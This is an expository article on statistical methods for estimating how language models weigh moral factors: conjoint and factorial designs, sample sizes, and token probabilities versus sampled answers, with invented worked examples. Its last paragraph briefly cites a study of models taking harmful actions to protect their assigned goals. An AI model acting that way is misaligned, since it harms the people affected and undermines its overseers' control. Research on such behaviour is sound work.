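# Statistical methods for estimating how language models weigh moral factors

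## What a factor weight is and what is needed to estimate one

A factor weight is a number that measures how much a feature of a moral case affects a language model's answers. Researchers often study these effects by writing short cases, varying their features and recording how the answers change. The cases may differ in how many people are at risk, how old they are, or whether they broke the law. If a model saves a group of pedestrians in 80 of 100 runs when the group is young and in 60 of 100 when it is old, the difference between the age groups is 20 percentage points. Social scientists developed the methods for estimating factor weights in surveys of people, long before researchers applied them to language models.

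### Verdicts and weights

Most tests of a model's moral judgement score its verdicts. The researcher poses a case, the model picks an answer, and the score is the share of answers that match a reference, often people's answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral judgement. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 23 tested how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Snoswell and colleagues criticise some of those 23 for inferring what mattered from shifts in the answers as the scenario changed, without testing whether the model could identify the relevant facts for itself. The criticism is fair if the aim is to test moral perception, but inference from shifts in answers is how one estimates a factor weight, and it does not rely on the model's own account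 of its reasons.

A model's explanation of its choices can be badly wrong. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, found that Google's PaLM 2 tended to save less fit people over athletes, and asked the model why. Many of the replies gave fewer deaths as the reason, even though the two groups were the same size.

A score for agreement has a different weakness, because it can rise while the weights stay far apart. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral stories from the cognitive science literature, collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people on whether each protagonist had acted permissibly, and put the same stories to a range of models. Newer models agreed with people more often. GPT-4 matched the human verdict (yes, no or divided) on about 42 per cent of the stories, against about 27 per cent for the much older GPT-2. But when Nie and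 colleagues broke the answers down by factor, none of the models showed a clear difference between harm that is a side effect of a rescue and harm that is the means to it, whereas people generally judge the side effect more leniently. These models are all long out of date, but the same problem can arise with any model. If the factors in most test cases favour the same verdict, two respondents will agree on most verdicts however differently they weigh the factors.

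Weights also carry over to cases that nobody has tested. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating organs for transplant could not test it on every possible pair of patients, but it could find out what the model's choices depend on and whether they depend on anything they shouldn't. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a *Nature* paper on this problem by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind and other universities. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. They propose testing for competence by varying relevant and irrelevant details in the same question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually fine if it is part of a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.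 A model that gives the day of the week sizeable weight is flawed, even if most of its verdicts look sensible.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to existing measures of competence because they use human judgements as the correct answers, which is awkward where people hold different values. This objection affects what one can conclude from a difference between model and human weights, but a researcher can still estimate both without deciding what they ought to be.

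### Factors, levels and tasks

A factor is a feature that the researcher varies on purpose, such as age, and a level is one of its values, such as young. A scenario is one moral case with a fixed level of every factor. In a choice task, the respondent sees two or more options and picks one. In a rating task, the respondent judges each option separately, such as on a scale from 1 to 7. The yes-or-no question about a single act in *MoCa* is a very coarse rating. The two tasks can give different impressions of the same respondent. Someone who would rate both of two rescues as good still has to abandon one group in a choice task, which makes small differences in weight easier to see.

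Studies in this literature use two kinds of weight. The average effect is the change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes level, averaged over the other factors. The utility weight is the change a factor produces in the log-odds of a choice. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it. The same change in log-odds changes the probability a lot when the choice is near even and hardly at all when it is near certain.

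Estimating either kind of weight requires scenarios in which the factor varies independently of the others. If the younger group is always the larger one, no amount of data will separate the effect of age from the effect of number. Estimation also requires enough answers to tell a real shift from chance. Comparing a model with people requires human answers too, preferably to the same scenarios in the same words, and researchers seldom have those.

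### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, after "so long and thanks for", the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and the other tokens less (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, the program samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

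In a moral choice task, the researcher describes the scenario, labels the options A and B, and asks the model for one of the labels. The model then gives some probability to A, some to B, and the rest to other tokens, including those that would begin a refusal. Careful wording keeps the rest small. For example, one prompt that Jurafsky and Martin give for a different task lists the permitted answers as letters in brackets and ends just after an opening bracket, so the model is far more likely to continue with one of those letters than with anything else. The researcher can read the probabilities of the two labels directly, if the model's developer makes them available, or estimate them by sampling many answers and counting how often each label appears. A probability of 0.80 on A describes only how likely the model is to write A, and may differ from the confidence the model would state if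 asked.

Temperature is a setting that changes a model's token probabilities before sampling. The formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. If a model gives A 0.80 and B 0.20 at temperature 1, the same scores give A about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.67 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1, so the share of answers saving A can rise from two thirds to essentially all of them without any change to the model. Studies differ on this setting. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, drew 100 answers per condition at temperature 0.7, while Takemoto (2023) left each model at its default.

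Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so by the time the model reaches the label, the reasoning has often nearly determined it. Most of the randomness then comes from which line of reasoning the model started on. The probability of A, read just before the label, may be 0.99 in one run and 0.02 in the next. Reasoning can also shift the average answer. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with human averages and found that those that reasoned at length came closer to the averages, with the largest gain among small models. A weight therefore describes a model at particular settings, and a study that omits the temperature or the reasoning mode has not fully specified what it measured.

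### The Moral Machine

Collecting human answers is slow and expensive, so many studies reuse existing ones, usually from the Moral Machine. Visitors to this website judged what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions, collected between June 2016 and December 2017 from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

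Visitors saw two pictures side by side and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group; in the other, it swerves and kills the other group. Each group had one to five characters from a set of twenty that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The deaths and the characters' identities were all certain.

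The design covered nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two for each character factor and one entirely random. The website varied the three situational factors at random alongside the character factors. Awad and colleagues counted about 26 million possible scenarios, excluding the random ones, so hardly anyone saw the same scenario twice.

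The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When a younger group faced an older one, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older. Visitors had to spare one group or the other, so they spared the younger group about three times in four. Keeping the car on course had an advantage of only 0.06 over swerving.

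These respondents were self-selected. Among those who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the population, the effects kept their direction and order for every factor except whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, which gives some reassurance about the US results. Answers also varied by country. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, so comparing a model with "people" in general means comparing it with an average over groups that disagree.

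The format of the dilemmas also differed, which matters more for language models than it did for the original study. Visitors looked at pictures and could click a button for a written description. The models in Takemoto's 2023 study read only text, which stated who would die, who would live and who was crossing on a red signal. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who had opened the written description. Those visitors may have been more attentive, but some of the gap between a model and the human average could come from the difference between reading a dilemma and glancing at a picture of it.

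Researchers who borrow the published scores can also misread them. The Moral Machine's public portal rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives, although respondents there still favoured the larger group on balance. Ng and Kasneci, who used the country-level results to study which person a robot should help first, warn that these scores are not probabilities of choice, so their main test compares only the order of the countries.

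### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Someone can save group A or group B, but not both. One group is larger, one is younger, and only one was crossing the road lawfully. Each of these three factors favours either A or B, where "favours" means only that the group is the larger, the younger or the lawful one. This gives eight possible cases, four of which are in the table.

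| Number favours | Age favours | Law favours | People: share saving A | Model: share saving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| A | A | B | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| A | B | A | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| A | B | B | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The other four cases are the same, but with A and B swapped. For example, if all three factors favour B, 12% of people save A, and the model saves A in 1% of its answers.

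In the column for people, a share of 0.77 may come from a majority who would always save A and a minority who never would. In the model's column, it is the share of A among many answers from one system to one question. In the last row, where the larger group is both older and at fault, people split evenly, while the model still saves the larger group about three times in four.

In every row, the model's share is further from one half than people's. Real models have shown the same tendency. Takemoto reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people on several factors. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, some models called tragic trade-offs difficult but resolved them almost uniformly, while people in earlier research had chosen more or less at random.

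Comparing the first row of the example with the third, and the second with the fourth, shows the effect of age, because only age differs within each pair. Does this model weigh age as people do?

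## Designing the scenarios

The eight cases in the running example cross three factors with two levels each, so they form a small experimental design. A real study usually has more factors, more levels and a limited budget. The designer has to decide what the respondent will judge, which combinations of levels to include, how to word and order the scenarios, and how many to generate. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct during the analysis.

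### Rating one case or choosing between two

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, collected both choices and ratings in one survey. Respondents saw two imaginary presidential candidates side by side, chose one, and then rated each from 1 to 7. Ratings carry more detail than choices because a respondent can like both candidates or neither. Choosing one candidate means rejecting the other, so each pair yields only one observation. Hainmueller and colleagues note that the choice may have influenced the ratings, which came straight after it. A model that still has its earlier choice in the conversation could be influenced in the same way, so it is safer to collect ratings and choices in separate conversations.

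There is some evidence that paired choices are more realistic. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared several survey designs with a benchmark of real decisions about immigrants. Pairs shown side by side came closest, with effects within 2 percentage points of the benchmark on average. This result may not carry over from people judging immigrants to a model deciding whom to rescue.

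A forced choice also gives respondents no way to say that a factor should not count at all. From several studies with a revised task, Bigman and Gray (2020) concluded in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally in the Moral Machine came from its trolley-type format. A respondent who thinks age is irrelevant still has to choose whom to save, and even a slight leaning towards the young will produce an effect of age. Similarly, a weight estimated from a model's forced choices describes what the model does when it must choose, and the model might well choose not to use the factor if it had the option.

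### Full, fractional and random designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Three factors with two levels each make eight cases, and ten such factors make 1,024. Each level of one factor appears equally often with each level of the others, so the researcher can estimate the effect of every factor and also every interaction, which is a change in one factor's effect when another factor changes level. Models answer fast enough to make large designs practical, such as the 13,122 driving scenarios in *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025). But the number of combinations grows quickly as factors and levels are added. Hainmueller and colleagues described imaginary candidates using six features with six levels and two features with two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. These form almost 35 billion ordered pairs, and the study's 311 respondents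 judged 1,733 pairs.

A fractional factorial design uses a selected part of the full set, and a careless selection can ruin the study. Suppose a researcher keeps only these four scenarios from the running example:

| Scenario | Number favours | Age favours | Law favours | People: share saving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 0.88 |
| 2 | A | B | B | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | A | A | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.12 |

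The younger group is always the lawful one. On average, 69 per cent of people save group A when it is younger and lawful, and 31 per cent do when it is older and at fault, a difference of 38 percentage points. That difference could come entirely from age, entirely from lawfulness, or from any mixture of the two. Statisticians call such factors confounded, or aliased.

One more scenario separates the effect of the law from that of age. When A is larger and younger but at fault, 77 per cent of people save it. This scenario differs from scenario 1 only in the law, which therefore accounts for 0.11, and from scenario 2 only in age, which accounts for the other 0.27.

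The researcher can avoid this problem by reversing the law in scenarios 3 and 4, which changes the shares saving A to 0.31 and 0.23. Each of the four combinations of any two factors then appears exactly once, and the same simple comparison gives 0.23 for age and 0.15 for the law.

This set also has a drawback, though a smaller one. Age now favours A exactly when number and law favour the same group, so an interaction between number and law would look like an effect of age. The invented data contain no such interaction, because swapping the two groups reverses the answers. Across all eight cases, the average share saving A is 0.50 whether or not number and law agree. Ratings of single cases lack this symmetry, so anyone who uses only a fraction of the possible cases there has to assume that some interactions are negligible.

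In a random conjoint design, a program randomly draws a level for each factor in every scenario. Hainmueller and colleagues proved that if the program draws a factor independently of all the others, the average answer at one level minus the average answer at the other is an unbiased estimate of that factor's average effect. The proof doesn't assume anything about how respondents combine the factors. Two factors can still be correlated by chance, but in 3,000 scenarios the correlation is typically about 0.02. With thousands of possible cases, most appear once or never, so the design is better for estimating average effects and simple interactions than for estimating the answer to any one case.

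The terms "factorial design" and "conjoint design" can be confusing because both refer to experiments that vary several factors at once. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) uses "factorial design" when each respondent judges one profile and "conjoint design" when each compares two.

Studies of language models have often used less varied scenarios than they could have. Moral Machine scenarios target one character factor at a time, but their situational factors also vary, so a regression can estimate each factor's weight from the scenarios in which that factor differs. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that earlier studies changed one factor between the two groups, held the rest equal, and produced answers unsuitable for regression. However, the Moral Machine data include few choices between a younger group and a larger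 one, which are needed to check whether age has the same weight when the older group is larger.

Randomisation cannot separate the effects of several things bundled into a single level. In the 2023 study, Takemoto followed the Moral Machine in counting pregnant women and executives as characters of higher social value and criminals as characters of lower value. An effect of "social value" might therefore come from pregnancy, wealth or crime. To find out which, a researcher would have to vary them as separate factors.

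### Combinations that cannot occur

Constrained randomisation excludes combinations that make no sense by drawing at random only from the permitted ones. Passengers in a car cannot cross the road on a red signal, so only groups of pedestrians can break the crossing law. In a second survey, about admitting immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded profiles of doctors and research scientists with less than two years of college, and allowed claims of persecution only from countries where they were plausible, such as Iraq and Sudan.

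The constraint makes the factors correlated again, and the analysis has to correct for this. For example, a study might never show a child crossing unlawfully. Suppose its respondents save lawful children in 70 per cent of cases, lawful old people in 50 per cent and unlawful old people in 40 per cent, and half the old people cross unlawfully. A simple comparison then gives 70 per cent for children and 45 per cent for old people, a difference of 25 percentage points. Part of that difference is due to the old people who cross unlawfully. Among lawful pedestrians alone, the difference is 20 points.

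In general, the researcher groups the scenarios by the other factor in the constraint, calculates the difference in responses between the two levels of the factor being measured within each group where both can occur, and averages these differences using the known probability of each group. The resulting weight applies only to those groups. In the imagined study, it describes the effect of age among lawful pedestrians, and the data do not show how respondents would treat a child who was at fault. It is therefore better to forbid only the combinations that a respondent could not make sense of and to keep those that are merely unusual.

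### Order and wording

A respondent may favour the first option because it comes first. Hainmueller and colleagues had to assume that the order of the two profiles did not matter, and they recommend testing this by comparing the effects in each position. With a language model, the researcher can show every scenario twice, with the two groups swapped, and average the answers. Suppose a model saves the younger group in 75 per cent of runs when that group comes first and in 55 per cent when it comes second. The average is 65 per cent, but a study that always put the younger group first would report 75. An option's position and label can also have separate effects, and testing both takes four versions of each scenario, so that each group appears in both positions under both labels.

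Balancing the order of the groups removes the bias towards one group, but the estimated effects can still be too small. If a model picks the first option in 40 per cent of scenarios regardless of what they contain, every average effect comes out 40 per cent smaller, even with perfect balance. It helps to report how often the answer changes when the groups trade places, since a small weight may reflect answers that did not depend on the scenario's content.

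The order of the scenarios matters for people too, because they may judge the fifth dilemma in light of the first four. A researcher can rule this out for a model by starting a new conversation for each scenario.

Giving models and people the same wording conflicts with the usual practice of adjusting a prompt until it works. Xu and colleagues tried their prompt on 100 random scenarios over five rounds, revising it with the model's help until the responses were stable. That is reasonable in a study of models alone, but the revised wording differs from anything people have answered, so a later difference in weights between models and people might be due to the wording. It is safer to settle the text first and then give it to both groups.

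### Matching the distribution of the other factors

A factor's average effect depends on which scenarios are averaged. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) formally defines this effect as an average over the joint distribution of the other factors. If the effect of age varies with those factors, two studies with different mixtures of scenarios will get different averages from the same respondents.

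The running example shows how much the mix of scenarios can change an average effect. Among people, age has an effect of 0.19 when number and law favour the same group and 0.27 when they conflict. The average effect of age would therefore be about 0.20 in a study where they agree in 90 per cent of scenarios, and about 0.26 in one where they conflict in 90 per cent. For the model, the two effects are 0.02 and 0.15, so the same change in the mix would move its average from about 0.03 to 0.14, even if it answered each case the same way.

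Giving every level of a factor equal probability can hide effects in real data too. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 per cent did this for every factor. They then reanalysed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of politicians. In the original analysis, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

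A study that compares a model's answers with existing human answers should generate its scenarios with the human study's program, as Takemoto did by following the Moral Machine's procedure. If that is impossible, the researcher can reweight both sets of answers to the same mix of scenarios, provided that both studies included every combination of factors in that mix.

### How many scenarios

Consider a two-level factor that favours A in half of N scenarios and B in the other half, with one answer to each. Write p₁ and p₀ for the probabilities of saving A in the two halves. The standard error of the average effect, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, is

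√( p₁(1 − p₁)/(N/2) + p₀(1 − p₀)/(N/2) ).

Because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the standard error is at most 1/√N, which is 0.02 for 2,500 scenarios.

Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of a given size. At the customary 5 per cent significance level, that requires an effect of 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the desired power. Detecting an effect of 0.05 therefore requires an N of (2.8/0.05)², or about 3,100 scenarios. Detecting an effect of 0.10 requires about 800, and detecting one of 0.02 requires nearly 20,000.

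More ambitious questions require more scenarios. Testing whether the effect of age differs by 0.05 between lawful and unlawful cases takes about 12,500 scenarios, because the researcher has to compare two estimates that each come from half the data. If a factor has six equally frequent levels, comparing two of them with the same precision takes about 9,400. In *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, Schuessler and Freitag (2020) give general formulas for forced choices and note that few researchers plan their sample sizes explicitly.

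Studies of language models have tended to choose the number of scenarios according to budget. In 2023, Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios but put only 10,000 of them to GPT-4 because of the cost, and acknowledged that the numbers were not based on a power calculation. In the 2026 study, Takemoto used 10,000 for most models and 5,000 for those that reason at length. These samples are plenty for a factor that varies in every scenario. But if the generator divides 5,000 scenarios equally among six character factors, only about 830 concern age, and the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect is close to 0.10. That is enough to detect a preference for sparing the young as large as the one humans show, but not to reliably detect weaker preferences.

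These calculations count scenarios, and repeated answers to one scenario do not add to the count. If a model answers 30 scenarios 100 times each, the researcher learns a lot about those 30 but very little about others. A large total of responses can hide how many scenarios a study used. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 responses to test whether nine models change their answers to factual and moral questions when told that experts or most people favour a particular answer. Each model received each question in 36 versions, so the responses cover 3,000 distinct questions. Comparing versions of the same question is an efficient way to measure the effect of the added remark, but a study of how the content of the questions matters would have only 3,000 cases.

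### Annotating existing stories: MoCa

All the designs so far generate scenarios by switching levels on and off. Some moral distinctions resist this. Whether a death is the means to a rescue or its side effect depends on the whole structure of a story, and a template that swaps a few words may produce something absurd. *MoCa* took the alternative route. Nie and colleagues took its moral stories from four psychology papers, whose original authors had already classified them on five factors:

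| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Causal role | The harm is the means to the rescue, or a side effect of it |
| Personal force | The agent harms someone directly, or through a device |
| Evitability | The victim would otherwise have been unharmed, or would have suffered the harm anyway |
| Beneficence | The agent also benefits, or only others do |
| Locus of intervention | The agent acts on the threat (a hijacked plane), or on the potential victims |

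The human respondents came from the United States and the United Kingdom and read five or six stories each. In 29 of the 62 stories, neither answer was chosen by a clear majority of them.

Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of a factor by taking the average answer for stories with one level of the factor and subtracting the average for stories with the other, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For older models, they used the probability of "yes" instead of an answer. The chat models did not provide probabilities, so they used one reply per story and counted "not sure" as 0.5. They had first asked for ten replies to a few stories at a high temperature, and got the same reply every time. They computed 95 per cent intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recording how much the estimate varied. If the interval for a factor included zero, they treated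 its direction as unknown.

Results for the individual factors were more varied than the overall agreement scores. People were more lenient towards acts that also benefited the agent, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT tended to favour acts that benefited only others. Only those two models shared people's aversion to personal force. GPT-4, ChatGPT and an early version of Claude were much more accepting than the other models of harm that would have happened anyway. GPT-4 seemed to prefer acting on the threat over acting on the victims, but the interval for that estimate included zero.

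Those intervals were bound to be wide because the study had so few stories. About 48 had a label for each of the first four factors, and only about ten had one for the locus of intervention. For causal role, the labels split 30 to 18. With one yes-or-no reply per story, the standard error could be as high as 0.15, so an effect might have to reach 0.4 before the study could reliably detect it. For the locus of intervention, where the labels split about six to four, an effect might have to reach 0.9. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate preference, so it is hard to conclude much from its finding that no model clearly distinguished means from side effects.

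A larger problem is that nobody assigned the factors at random. Nie and colleagues argue that stories from different papers, written to test different theories, should contain a roughly random mixture of factors, though they concede that their selection may have biased the estimates. Bias seems more likely than a random mixture, because psychologists choose combinations deliberately and all the stories came from the same four papers. For example, the dataset's documentation lists two versions of a story about a burning building. In the first, the harm is personal and is the means to the rescue, while in the second it is impersonal and accidental. People in the original study gave them average ratings of 3.40 and 5.28, respectively. As in the confounded table, both factors change together, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of personal force from that of causal role. Different stories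 also vary in ways that none of the five labels covers, such as the number of deaths and the setting.

In *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues asked several models to label the factors in passages from the stories, a check that generated designs often lack. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, was right 71 per cent of the time overall but only 58 per cent of the time on causal role, which is worse than always giving the more common label. If a model cannot tell a means from a side effect, its weight on that factor may be near zero for that reason, and not because it treats the distinction as unimportant.

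A researcher could keep the realism of such stories and fix much of the design by rewriting each one in every sensible combination of factor levels. The burning building story would then need four versions, crossing personal force with causal role, and each comparison would hold the rest of the story constant. Writing the versions takes skill, and some may be impossible. But even 62 stories would support much firmer conclusions this way, because differences between stories would no longer be mistaken for effects of the factors.

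## Recording answers as token probabilities or as samples

For each scenario, the researcher needs the probability that the model saves group A. With human respondents, this requires asking many people and counting their answers. With a language model, the researcher can either sample many answers or read the token probabilities of the answer labels. Reading the probabilities takes far less computation than collecting hundreds of answers, and for some models it gives the same result. For others, it reduces computation very little or gives a number unrelated to the answer the model would have written.

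### Reading the token probabilities

The researcher ends the prompt where the next token should be a label, such as A or B, and runs the model for one step. Interfaces usually return the logarithm of each token's probability, so the researcher first undoes the logarithm. Several tokens can express the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and their probabilities have to be added together. The last step, renormalising, divides the total for A by the total for both labels:

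p(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B)),

where q is the probability before the division. If A has 0.72, B has 0.18 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, then p(A) is 0.80. Renormalising also discards the probability of a refusal, so it is worth keeping the original figures. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula for yes-or-no verdicts.

The method also works for ratings. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked several models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and recorded the probability of each digit. If a model gives a probability of 0.55 to a rating of 5 and 0.45 to a rating of 2, its mean rating is 3.65, but recording only its most likely answer would give 5.

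Good answer labels are single tokens that leave little probability for anything else. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labelled its two options 1 and 2, and these labels received nearly all of the returned probability in every model.

### Counting sampled answers

To estimate the same probability by sampling, the researcher sends the prompt M times, each time in a new conversation, and sorts the responses into A, B and refusals. The share of A among the usable answers estimates p(A), with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). In the last row of the running example, the model saves A in 77 per cent of its answers. The standard error of that share would be 0.09 with 20 answers, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. Small samples also miss rare choices. If a model saves B in 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 20 will contain no B about 82 per cent of the time.

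Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave this procedure a formal basis. They defined the probability of an action as the total probability of every text that expresses a preference for it, such as "A" or "I would choose A". They could not compute this total, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and the interfaces for GPT-4 and Claude did not provide token probabilities. Instead, they sampled responses at temperature 1 and assigned each to an action. They did this for six forms of every question, made from three templates and two orders of the options, and averaged the results. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses their measure.

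Under this definition, a choice depends on the whole response, so the probability of a token at one position is sure to match the probability of the choice only if that token determines the answer.

### Why the averages agree but the variances differ

A model that is free to phrase its answer may write "I would save group A" in one run and "Based on the information provided, I would save group B" in the next. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) handle this variation by finding the first token that settles which option the model has chosen and reading the token probabilities at that position.

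Let b be the renormalised probability of A at that point. It can differ between runs because the preceding text differs. Let Y be 1 if the model chooses A in that run and 0 if it chooses B. Given the preceding text, Y is a single random draw with probability b of being 1, so its expected value is b. Averaging over all the texts that could have come before gives

E[Y] = E[b].

The average token probability at the point of decision equals the long-run share of choices. The proof requires sampling every token in proportion to its original probability, with a temperature of 1 and no tokens excluded.

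The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into the average variance that remains once b is known and the variance of its expected value as b changes. A yes-or-no draw with probability b has a variance of b(1 − b), so

Var(Y) = E[b(1 − b)] + Var(b).

The first term comes from the final draw between A and B, and the second from the text written before it. Recording b instead of Y removes the first term, so the average of b never varies more than the share of choices over the same number of runs. The two vary equally only if b is always 0 or 1.

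How much this saves depends on what comes before the label. In these three invented cases, the model saves A 77 per cent of the time:

| Text before the label | Values of b across runs | E[b(1 − b)] | Var(b) | Runs needed by counting, relative to reading b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 every time | 0.177 | 0 | One reading of b is exact |
| A short opening | 0.87 in half the runs, 0.67 in the other half | 0.167 | 0.010 | About 18 times as many |
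| Long reasoning | 0.99 in 78% of runs, 0.01 in 22% | 0.010 | 0.167 | About 1.06 times as many |

Sun and Zhang measured the saving in a shopping task with no moral content. They asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers were offered at 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each price 1,000 times at temperature 1. The decision came at about the sixth token on average, but its position varied.

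The share of runs choosing Pampers and the average token probability were almost identical at every price. The average variance across prices was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for token probabilities, a ratio of 24. By the formula above, about 96 per cent of the variance in choices came from the final draw.

They then estimated a utility weight for price. Getting within 10 per cent of the full-data value in 95 per cent of attempts took 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with choices. Getting within 5 per cent took 16 and 383. Choices therefore needed about 19 and 24 times as many runs, which they summarise as up to 20 times less computation for token probabilities. When they repeated the study with the newer GPT-5.2, the reduction was only about sixfold.

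The proof also holds for moral choices because it does not depend on the subject. The size of the saving does not carry over, as the difference between the two models suggests. That saving also applies to repeated runs of the same scenario, while a study of factor weights needs many different scenarios. Suppose a researcher draws scenarios at random from the eight cases in the running example and compares the model's average answers when age favours A and when it favours B. Within each half, a single sampled answer has a variance of about 0.248. An exact probability still has a variance of 0.176 because the scenarios differ in number and law. Reading probabilities would therefore reduce the number of scenarios needed to detect an effect of 0.05 from 3,100 to about 2,200, which is useful but much less than a twentyfold saving. Adjusting for number and law in a regression would remove more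 of the variance and increase the benefit.

To find the point of decision, Sun and Zhang's software scans the response for the first word that names an option. This could pick the wrong word in a response such as "Although group B is younger, I would save group A". The software can also start scanning only after a marker such as "Answer:", or use a second model to find the right token.

### When the first token is not the answer

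Most studies avoid the search by reading only the first token of the response. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways this can fail. The model may start with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with an ordinary word that looks like a label, as in "A possible answer could be C".

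Their remedy is to write the opening of the model's response, such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and read the next token. Across 14 sets of questions, this raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models they tested by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. On a set of questions about moral decisions, seven models improved, but the accuracy of Gemma-7B fell from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so a researcher who uses such an opening has to compare the result with the model's complete answers.

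Renormalising can hide this kind of failure completely. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed several models a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right and offered five numbers as answers. One small model, Qwen3-4B, nearly always gave a letter the highest probability. The five numbers typically had a total probability of about one in a thousand trillion, yet renormalising turned this into a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts scored an average of 0.49 at predicting which questions a reader would get right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues started the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. A moral story copied from a questionnaire along with its original question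 could cause the same error.

The total probability on the labels before renormalising is therefore an essential check. Guo and colleagues treat a median below one half as a warning, and all nine models they checked with this prompt fell below it until the researchers supplied the opening words. A reading with a low total can still be informative. In another test, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but their renormalised values still predicted quite well whether the model's answers to trivia questions were correct. The labels also need to begin with different tokens. If the model's vocabulary splits every option into a space followed by a digit, the first token is the same for all of them and can't distinguish them.

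Token probabilities and sampled answers agree well when the prompt tightly restricts the answer format. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared first-token probabilities with 100 sampled answers per question at temperature 1, using four small open models and questions from the World Values Survey. The average similarity was 0.980, where 1 means identical distributions, and the lowest average for any model was 0.960. Their prompts included three worked examples with one-letter replies, which probably improved the agreement. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, also got equivalent results from the two methods when they asked open models to pick the moral of a fable. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports close agreement in a task where the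 model's action almost always followed directly from a short answer token.

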